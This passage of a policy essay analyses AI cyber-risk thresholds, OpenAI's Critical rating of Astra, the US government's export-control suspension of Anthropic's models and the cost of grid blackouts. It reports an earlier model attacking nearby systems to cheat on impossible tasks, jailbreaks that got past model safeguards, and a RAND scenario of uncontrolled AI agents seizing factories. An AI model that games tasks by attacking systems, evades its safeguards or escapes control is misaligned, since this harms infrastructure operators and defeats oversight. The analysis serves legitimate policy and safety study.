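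OpenAI continued smaller training runs under the new controls, although the framework requires a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra as Critical and was writing the necessary rules in the meantime. An outsider can't easily settle the point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes what safeguards for a Critical model must prevent, but it sets no threshold for judging whether they are adequate.

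In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have learned the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In other tests, run by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

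The evidence is strong on finding and exploiting flaws in difficult software, but less direct on the threshold's "many hardened real-world critical systems". The post discusses browser software and an operating system, but no pump controllers, grid equipment or hospital devices. This gap matters less because utilities also run ordinary browsers and operating systems. A flaw in an engineer's computer could serve the same purpose as the stolen passwords in the Ukrainian attack. OpenAI also summarises the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than the framework's "without human intervention" if a person still chooses the target and sets up the tools.

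OpenAI judged that its safeguards nevertheless reduced the risk enough for release. When tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one would work about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has further defences, including programs that screen conversations and tighter limits on accounts it considers risky, so a jailbreak that gets past the model does not necessarily lead to an attack.

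OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave models very difficult or impossible tasks, with a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Because the tests recreated one known failure, they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI did not think to recreate.

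On 3 September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra and called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI released the model to the public despite its Critical rating, but initially restricted its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company planned to extend access to these abilities through Daybreak Blue, its access level for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers more specialised models for authorised attack testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly stop other users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

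OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to its next release, GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, which it launched on 5 November. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and that all approved Daybreak Red customers were due to get it within weeks. The rating established that both Critical models needed strong safeguards, but they reached very different groups of users because other judgements determined who could use each one.

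### From a dangerous ability to an amount of damage

The case for thresholds is that they let a developer act before it knows what an attack would look like. In August OpenAI needed to know only that Astra might build new exploits for well-protected systems, which it could test directly, and not whether someone might use the model against a water company or a bank. A written threshold also commits a company before it has a finished product to sell, when following the rule doesn't yet mean giving up sales. It gives outsiders a commitment to hold the company to later, as the dispute over the framework's halt clause shows.

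Thresholds can give warning even when they seem remote. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the High level for cyber as vague and the Critical level as extremely high. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra as Critical about seven months later. A company that had waited to define Critical abilities until they seemed close would have had little time to prepare.

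The same commentary argues that cyber misuse is a fairly low-stakes problem when a company offers a model through its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for attackers who need the model throughout an operation. It is weaker for an attacker who has already used the model to build and save an exploit, because withdrawing the model would not delete the exploit. Defenders would then have to find and fix the flaw before the attacker used it.

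It is harder to estimate whether an exploit would lead to severe harm. An attacker would have to find the vulnerable software at an operator that many people depend on, get from there to the operational technology, and know enough about the equipment to stop it. The operator would have to fail to restore service quickly, and the attacker would have to do the same at enough other places. Exploit tests and cyber ranges cover the early steps but provide almost no information about how long recovery would take.

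Some newer tests come closer to physical equipment. Dragos, an operational technology security company, tried OpenAI's less restricted models in a mock power plant. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong on a grid. The flaws could expose the relays' settings and the logic for tripping breakers. That information would be valuable to someone planning a blackout, but the reported result does not include switching anything off.

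A threshold also does not separate larger risks from smaller ones above it. Two models can both be Critical even if one would add $1 billion to yearly losses and the other $100 billion. The difference matters for release because OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Blocking nine in ten attackers might be enough if each could black out a town for an afternoon, but far too little if one could black out a country for a month. Neither the framework's cyber levels nor the September post gives a probability or expected amount of damage for the remaining risk. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it from the test scores.

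Release decisions depend heavily on whether a developer judges safeguards to be strong enough, as the contrast with Anthropic shows. Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, kept Mythos Preview from the public, partly because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. Four months after Anthropic's assessment, OpenAI released Astra, which it had found to have reached the top level of its own cyber threshold. Astra's safeguards may have been better than those available in May. The companies may also have tolerated different amounts of risk, but neither published a figure that would allow a comparison.

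OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new level of capability, so that cautious companies don't lose business to careless ones. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If companies used the same text, they could compare perplexity scores more easily than the results of private hacking tests. But the proposal is mainly about keeping very intelligent systems under human control, and perplexity is an even less direct measure than an exploit test of how many people would lose power or water.

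## The government case for treating model access as a national-security matter

The case for government intervention is that tools for attacking power grids and banks are a matter of national security, so a company should not have the final say over who gets them. OpenAI and Anthropic judged for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough to release a model, but in 2026 the US government began to intervene in these decisions. In April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos Preview. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models from everyone.

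### How officials picture a large attack

Officials use the colour-coded severity scale to rate an incident once it has begun, but they mostly rely on scenarios for attacks that haven't happened. In January 2024 Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, told a House committee that in a major conflict China could disrupt American pipelines, cut telecommunications, pollute water supplies and cripple transport. She said the aim would be to cause panic and make it harder for the United States to use its armed forces. She did not estimate how many people would be affected, how long the disruption would last or how much it would cost.

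*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scenario, Robot Insurgency. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit that advises the US government, ran it as a two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

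Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. All 11 participants in the last session came from government, while the third session had one official and 11 analysts.

Participants' preferred response depended mainly on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because they could not prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating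 data centres that the attackers might have reached.

Participants also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which systems those were, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Many doubted that the government had the AI expertise to analyse the attack without help from the companies that build the models.

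The 26 deaths are part of the scenario, so they are not evidence of what an AI-enabled attack would do. The participants' reactions are more informative. They discussed war, even though 26 deaths would not reach the casualty threshold in California and New York law unless at least 25 other people were seriously injured. They cared about who had attacked and whether more attacks were coming, which casualty counts and dollar losses don't measure. Focusing on those questions may be sensible during a crisis, but it gives little help in deciding beforehand whether a model is too dangerous to release.

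Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, and the attack in their scenario does not depend on a customer misusing a model. The exercise therefore supports backup systems and shutdown plans more directly than limits on who may use a model.

Officials' assessments of individual models are harder to examine because they mostly stay secret. The Commerce Department tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since June the National Security Agency (NSA) has been responsible for setting a classified threshold for models with dangerous hacking abilities. Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to get the desired score. But outsiders can't tell whether officials have estimated the damage from an attack or only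 measured what a model can do.

### Why a government might want the final say

A developer can see how its own customers use a model, but a government may know from intelligence that a foreign group has already broken into a water utility or is trying to get hold of a particular model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous claims that officials behind the June order feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through a flaw in Fable's safeguards. If that was the reason for the order, officials might have been unable to publish their evidence without exposing how they got it.

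The government also has reason to weigh losses that don't appear in a company's accounts. A developer earns money from each additional customer, but if one of those customers helps to black out a city, most of the losses fall on residents and businesses that never bought the model. The government has to organise the emergency response and, as in the RAND exercise, may have to decide whether to retaliate against another country. Some developers accept part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI called in June for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, and argued that democratic governments rather than individual companies should make AI safety decisions. The Decoder adds that such reviews would favour large, well-funded developers like OpenAI.

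Another reason for governments to act before harm is proven is that withdrawing a model later may be ineffective. Users keep any exploits they have saved, and anyone who has distilled the model, by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, keeps that second model. If a thief copies the model's parameters, the company loses control of it altogether. A government can lift a mistaken suspension within weeks, although it can't undo the harm already done to users and defenders.

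These arguments support giving a government the power to stop a release, but the government could still use that power badly. Officials have interests of their own, and in 2026 the US government was Anthropic's customer, its legal opponent and its overseer. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. When the evidence for stopping a release is secret, it is hard to tell whether officials are acting for security reasons or continuing that dispute.

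### The objection to 70 more organisations

In April, Anthropic planned to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos Preview, bringing the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous official. The administration objected that the model might be misused and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. The NSA was among the agencies already using the model.

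Some evidence supported the first concern. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model. As an illustration, if each organisation had an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39 percent with 50 organisations and 70 percent with 120. But the real chance per organisation is unknown, and a leak to a few curious forum users is far from an attack on a power grid.

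Anthropic disputed the second concern. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing additional partners with the government. Neither side published capacity figures. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was considering a large fundraising round partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. This suggests that computing capacity would eventually limit how far the company could expand, but it doesn't show that 70 more organisations would have been too many in April.

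The computing concern was whether the government would have to share a scarce service with other users, which also had nothing to do with how much damage an attacker might do. Protecting the government's access could still be a security interest, since the NSA might use the model to protect more people than a new partner would. The White House did not publicly make that comparison or publish an estimate of the damage that wider access could cause.

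No known legal order accompanied the April objection. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion more than twice as large as the plan the White House had opposed. Neither side appears to have publicly explained what had changed.

### A voluntary review, then a compulsory licence

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review for powerful models and gave federal agencies 60 days to design it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The review would apply to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass the classified threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

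Developers who took part could also work with the government to choose which organisations got early access, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing these organisations. A Cato Institute analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* warned that an administration could use this role against companies it was in conflict with.

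The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, could coordinate to find flaws and distribute fixes. These hospitals, banks and utilities are much smaller than the vendors Anthropic had chosen for their reach.

The order does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under a different law. The order did not prevent this, because it limits only the powers officials can draw from the order itself. But a developer reading it on 2 June could reasonably have expected a review before release and no threat of a shutdown afterwards.

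On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, which News Times (2026) carried, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

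Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

The flaw was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration complained Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. The company had also resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back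 online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If those tests are right, the uplift in the Amazon examples was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

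The tests don't establish how dangerous Fable 5 was, because they cover only what the Amazon researchers had already extracted. Officials may have feared that a jailbreak that worked for simple flaws three days after release would soon work for serious ones. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the outside testers had found one by the end of June, though they and others, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch.

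Anthropic's broader objection was that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases by all the leading companies, since all developers' safeguards have some weaknesses. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Outside reactions were mostly critical. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the directive "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness on national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company, arguing that if a developer keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually treat it as one. His argument has some force, because Anthropic had used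 warnings of catastrophic attacks to explain why it restricted Mythos Preview, and it was hardly surprising that officials then took the next Mythos model seriously. But this does not show that Fable 5, which had additional safeguards, posed the same danger.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision to Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a claim that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied. He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and independently assesses such models. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and argued that none was required.

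Kessler did not quantify the risk. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, let alone an estimate of people affected, money lost or deaths, and the government does not appear to have published one since. Officials did not need a damage estimate because the legal test Lutnick used requires only an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service will get hold of the technology.

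Even a rough estimate would have helped others judge the decision. Suppose the suspension cost users and the company $500 million and was certain to prevent an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. It would be worth the cost if the chance of that attack during the suspension was above 5 percent, or above 0.5 percent if the attack would cause $100 billion in damage. Only the chance added by Fable 5 or Mythos 5 counts, because the suspension would not have stopped an attacker who could do the same with GPT-5.5. The dispute over the Amazon examples was about that added chance, and neither side gave a figure for it.

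### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of a risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department had used similar private letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

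Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which regulators had treated as a service outside the export rules. The department might reply that users could distil the model from its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreign national in the United States as an export.

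Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The law firm accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm considers a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country.

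On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo. They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

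The choice of export law also affected who lost access. A jailbreak works the same way for American and foreign criminals, but export law targets foreigners. As written, the directive would have let American criminals keep access to Fable 5 while cutting off a foreign engineer working for a US utility. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, which removed the American criminals' access too but greatly increased the harm to legitimate users, including security teams in allied countries.

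### How access returned

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back several days earlier. On 26 June Lutnick lifted its licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. According to Bove, the list covers over 100 US companies and federal agencies, which Anthropic described as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government apparently cared more about knowing who the users were than about how many safeguards the model had.

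| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, once Anthropic restored access | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners | The general public |

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, The Next Web reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, computing power for government tests, and staff to work with the testers.

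With the government's help, Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to the company, it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had that opinion of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government had to shut down a public model before Anthropic blocked one technique. But only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion is public, and they may have formed it after the directive.

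The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. It would have helped in June, because a jailbreak that exposes only what weaker models can already do would score low on the first measure, however alarming it looked. But the four scores measure only how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, not how many people depend on the target or how long it would take to recover.

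### From the September accord to December

The US government's formal powers over new models changed little in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. An auditor might catch weak protection against jailbreaks or theft before an attacker does. A company that ignored the commitments would face no direct legal penalty, but the law firm notes that they can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A utility that sued a developer after an AI-enabled attack might therefore be able to use the accord in court.

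On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to use the new term and places no duties on private companies. The order gave his science adviser until late November to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", which only Congress can turn into law. As of early December, no law requiring government approval for new models appears to have followed.

Companies are under pressure to take part in the voluntary review because they have seen what else the government can do. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the June process. A developer deciding whether to submit a model for 30 days must consider the risk of a shutdown after release. That gives the government considerable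 influence without a published threshold, a damage estimate or a new law. One result is that Anthropic and the government jointly review applications for Anthropic's highest access tier.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate policy and consult infrastructure operators, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI technology from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

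Within two weeks, Clayton was explaining a failure that did not require an attacker. Between 12 and 17 November, problems hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several banks and an internal NSA network. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Clayton linked the NSA outage to software patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Senator Mark Warner described a wider problem, in which AI finds flaws in so many systems at once that organisations rush out fixes and break things in their haste.

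The evidence for Warner's scenario is thin beyond the NSA case. Microsoft blamed its outage on a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed its own on a software bug. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* reports that Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert who warned of worse failures to come, accepted that faulty updates had probably caused most of the problems. Faulty updates can stop essential services without any attack, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and controls on who may use a model cannot directly prevent them.

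Operators need help recovering from such failures, and the US government has fewer people to provide it than before. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which proposed in the spring to cut the agency's programmes by another $700 million.

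## Costing a single large attack, from $10 billion to $1 trillion

The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic without estimating the damage from an attack, but insurers need an estimate because they must hold enough money to pay claims. They usually imagine one attack in detail and add up the costs. AI researchers have since adopted this method to judge how much harm a model would have to enable to justify expensive safeguards. Estimates of the damage from a blackout affecting roughly 100 million Americans range from $100 billion to just over $1 trillion, and much of the difference comes from which losses the analysts count.

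### From lost power to lost money

A scenario estimate usually takes four steps. Analysts choose an event, decide how large an area loses power and how quickly the power returns, convert the missing electricity into lost output, and add indirect losses, such as those of a distant factory that can't get parts. The first two steps are guesses about an attack that hasn't happened. Economists have data for the other two, though mostly from much shorter outages.

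The best-known example is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, hired hackers spend months getting malicious software into the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States. In July, the software damages 50 generators, about 7 percent of the large ones in the region. The grid becomes unstable, and undamaged power stations disconnect to avoid damage. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, an area with 93 million people and 32 percent of US economic output. About half of the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City have none for up to two weeks, because companies don't want to restart their generators until they know what damaged the others.

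The researchers costed three variants. The second has slower repairs than the first, and the third also has twice as many damaged generators.

| Variant | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of the area has power | Outage-days | Direct losses | Lost US output over five years | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion | $21.4 billion |
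| Longer | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion | $40.0 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion | $71.1 billion |

One outage-day equals the whole region losing power for a day, so half the region losing power for two days also counts as one. The shorter variant lasts two weeks but totals only 3.78 outage-days, because most people get their power back early.

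Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) shows how the researchers turned outage-days into dollars. The region uses 951 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so 3.78 outage-days leave about 9.85 billion undelivered. They multiplied this by the "value of lost load", which is what a customer loses for each kilowatt-hour that doesn't arrive. Their values came from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria. For a 48-hour outage, they used $37.08 for shops and wholesalers, $3.14 for manufacturers and $2.21 for households. The average, weighted by how much electricity each group uses, works out at about $6.18:

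direct losses = 951 billion kWh × (3.78 ÷ 365) × $6.18 per kWh ≈ $60.9 billion

That is 53 times what the power companies would have earned by selling the electricity.

For the last step, the researchers used a model of the national economy built by Oxford Economics, a forecasting company. They assumed that during the outage the blacked-out area would lose all of its exports and half of its consumption and labour productivity. They also reduced market confidence by 5, 10 or 20 percent, depending on the variant. In the shorter variant, the modelled shortfall in US output was $243 billion over five years, which is four times the direct losses and roughly a quarter of 1 percent of what the country would otherwise have produced.

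### What the trillion-dollar figure depends on

Business Blackout is a stress test, and Lloyd's states that it "does not predict any catastrophes". It was meant to help insurers find out which policies would pay out after an attack on the grid and how large the total could get. The researchers tried to avoid an event that would lead the US government to cover insurers' losses, because they wanted to examine the policies. Severe assumptions are reasonable for that purpose, since an insurer that survives the test can probably survive a milder event, but they are less suitable for estimating what a real attack would probably cost.

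The estimated direct losses of $16.1 billion per outage-day exceed the region's normal output, which was about $4.97 trillion in 2013, or $13.6 billion a day. Some of the excess is reasonable, because a blackout also spoils food and inconveniences households, which economic output doesn't capture. But the estimate barely accounts for businesses that keep working on generators or make up lost production later. In the next step, the same researchers assumed workers would lose only half their productivity.

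The direct losses are also $16.1 billion per outage-day in all three variants, so a month-long blackout costs the same per day as a short one. The researchers had values only for outages of up to 48 hours and applied them to longer ones. They call this a worst case because the loss per kilowatt-hour falls for most businesses as an outage continues, though for households it rises from $1.70 in a four-hour outage to $2.21 in a 48-hour one. Households use more than a third of the region's electricity but account for only 12 percent of the direct losses, so the total depends mainly on businesses.

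Other choices could make the estimate too low. Lloyd's cites studies that put the loss to industrial customers at $10 to $50 per kilowatt-hour, at least three times the value used for manufacturers. The scenario includes deaths in nursing homes, hospital generator failures and a chemical leak that makes 10,000 people ill, but the economic total doesn't include a monetary value for the lives lost.

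The largest estimate depends most on the step from direct losses to lost output, which has the least evidence behind it. In the extreme variant, lost output is 4.6 times the direct losses, partly because the researchers assumed that confidence would fall by 20 percent and that businesses would move away. The gap is similar in a British scenario reported by Silicon UK, in which an attack on the country's power and water systems could cost up to £85 billion immediately and £442 billion over five years. No cyberattack has caused a blackout long enough to test either ratio.

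Lloyd's describes its scenario as improbable but within the 1-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. Its supporting statistics give little support for that judgement. In Appendix 2, the researchers analyse 1,102 US outages from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how rare very large ones are. The data list a July 2012 thunderstorm as cutting off 330,000 megawatts and 153 million customers, but the two grid regions in the scenario have a combined peak demand of only 194,000 megawatts. Someone probably entered a number of customers as megawatts. Even accurate data on storms and equipment failures would be little help in judging how likely an attack is.

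People who cite these figures often leave out the qualifications. Fortune (2015) reported that the insurance industry could lose "upwards of $71 billion", presenting the highest of three estimates as a minimum. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an attempt to model an attack carried out with AI, builds on the scenario and cites damage of about $500 billion. It uses a 2015 stress test for insurers that doesn't involve AI because few detailed public studies of extreme cyberattacks exist.

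### Borrowing the cost of a hurricane

Analysts without an economic model sometimes scale up the cost of a past disaster. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study of what could happen if people lost control of an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for a dollar estimate. Two of the 12 involved critical infrastructure. For half of the 12, they found an existing estimate of a similar event, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations. One scales up the losses from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States.

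The estimate depends heavily on which hurricane the analyst chooses. Sandy caused about $65 billion in damage in 2012 and cut off power to some 8.5 million customers, or about 21 million people. That is roughly $3,100 per person who lost power, or about $1 trillion for 340 million Americans. Maria caused about $90 billion in damage in 2017, most of it in Puerto Rico, which had 3.3 million people. That is about $27,000 per person, or about $9 trillion for 340 million Americans. These sums are illustrations that don't come from the playbook, but they show that the same method can give answers that differ by a factor of nine.

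Neither storm is a close match for a cyberattack. Much of the cost of a hurricane comes from wind and flooding, which destroy houses and roads whether or not the power stays on. Lloyd's points out that these losses are often hard to separate from the cost of the outage. Johansmeyer (2025), who compared several blackouts to assess what a cyberattack might do, argues that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, but after Maria, crews had to rebuild much of Puerto Rico's grid, and some customers waited most of a year for power. Johansmeyer also found no significant civil unrest in the blackouts he compared, whereas the Lloyd's scenario includes looting and unrest by the second week.

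Basing the estimate on a hurricane could also make it too low. After Sandy, thousands of repair workers came from states that still had power, but in a nationwide blackout no state would have crews to spare. Because the method could err in either direction, its errors are much harder to correct for than those of a method that always overstates the damage.

The analogy is less of a problem for sorting scenarios into broad groups, from minor failures to human extinction, as Stix and colleagues wanted to do. They placed scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100 based on the logarithm of the cost. Because $100 billion and $1 trillion are about seven points apart on this scale, a tenfold error would rarely change a scenario's group. But it could change a company's or government's decision about whether a model needs safeguards against a $10 billion attack or a $100 billion one. Stix and colleagues also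 used the cost estimate to measure both how severe an event would be and how hard it would be to stop, and acknowledged that cost may not be a perfect measure.

### The $100 billion attack in person-days

A newer study, published in July 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, starts with the damage and works backwards to the attack. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage.

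That is 700 million person-days, at about $143 each. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada gives a rough check. The official investigation cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for US losses. If about 40 million Americans lost power for an average of one day, the cost was between $100 and $250 per person-day, in 2003 dollars. UK Construction Media reports a London scenario in which an attack disrupts at least 1.5 million people and costs about £111 million a day, or up to £74 (about $95) per person-day. These comparisons are crude, but $143 is plausible.

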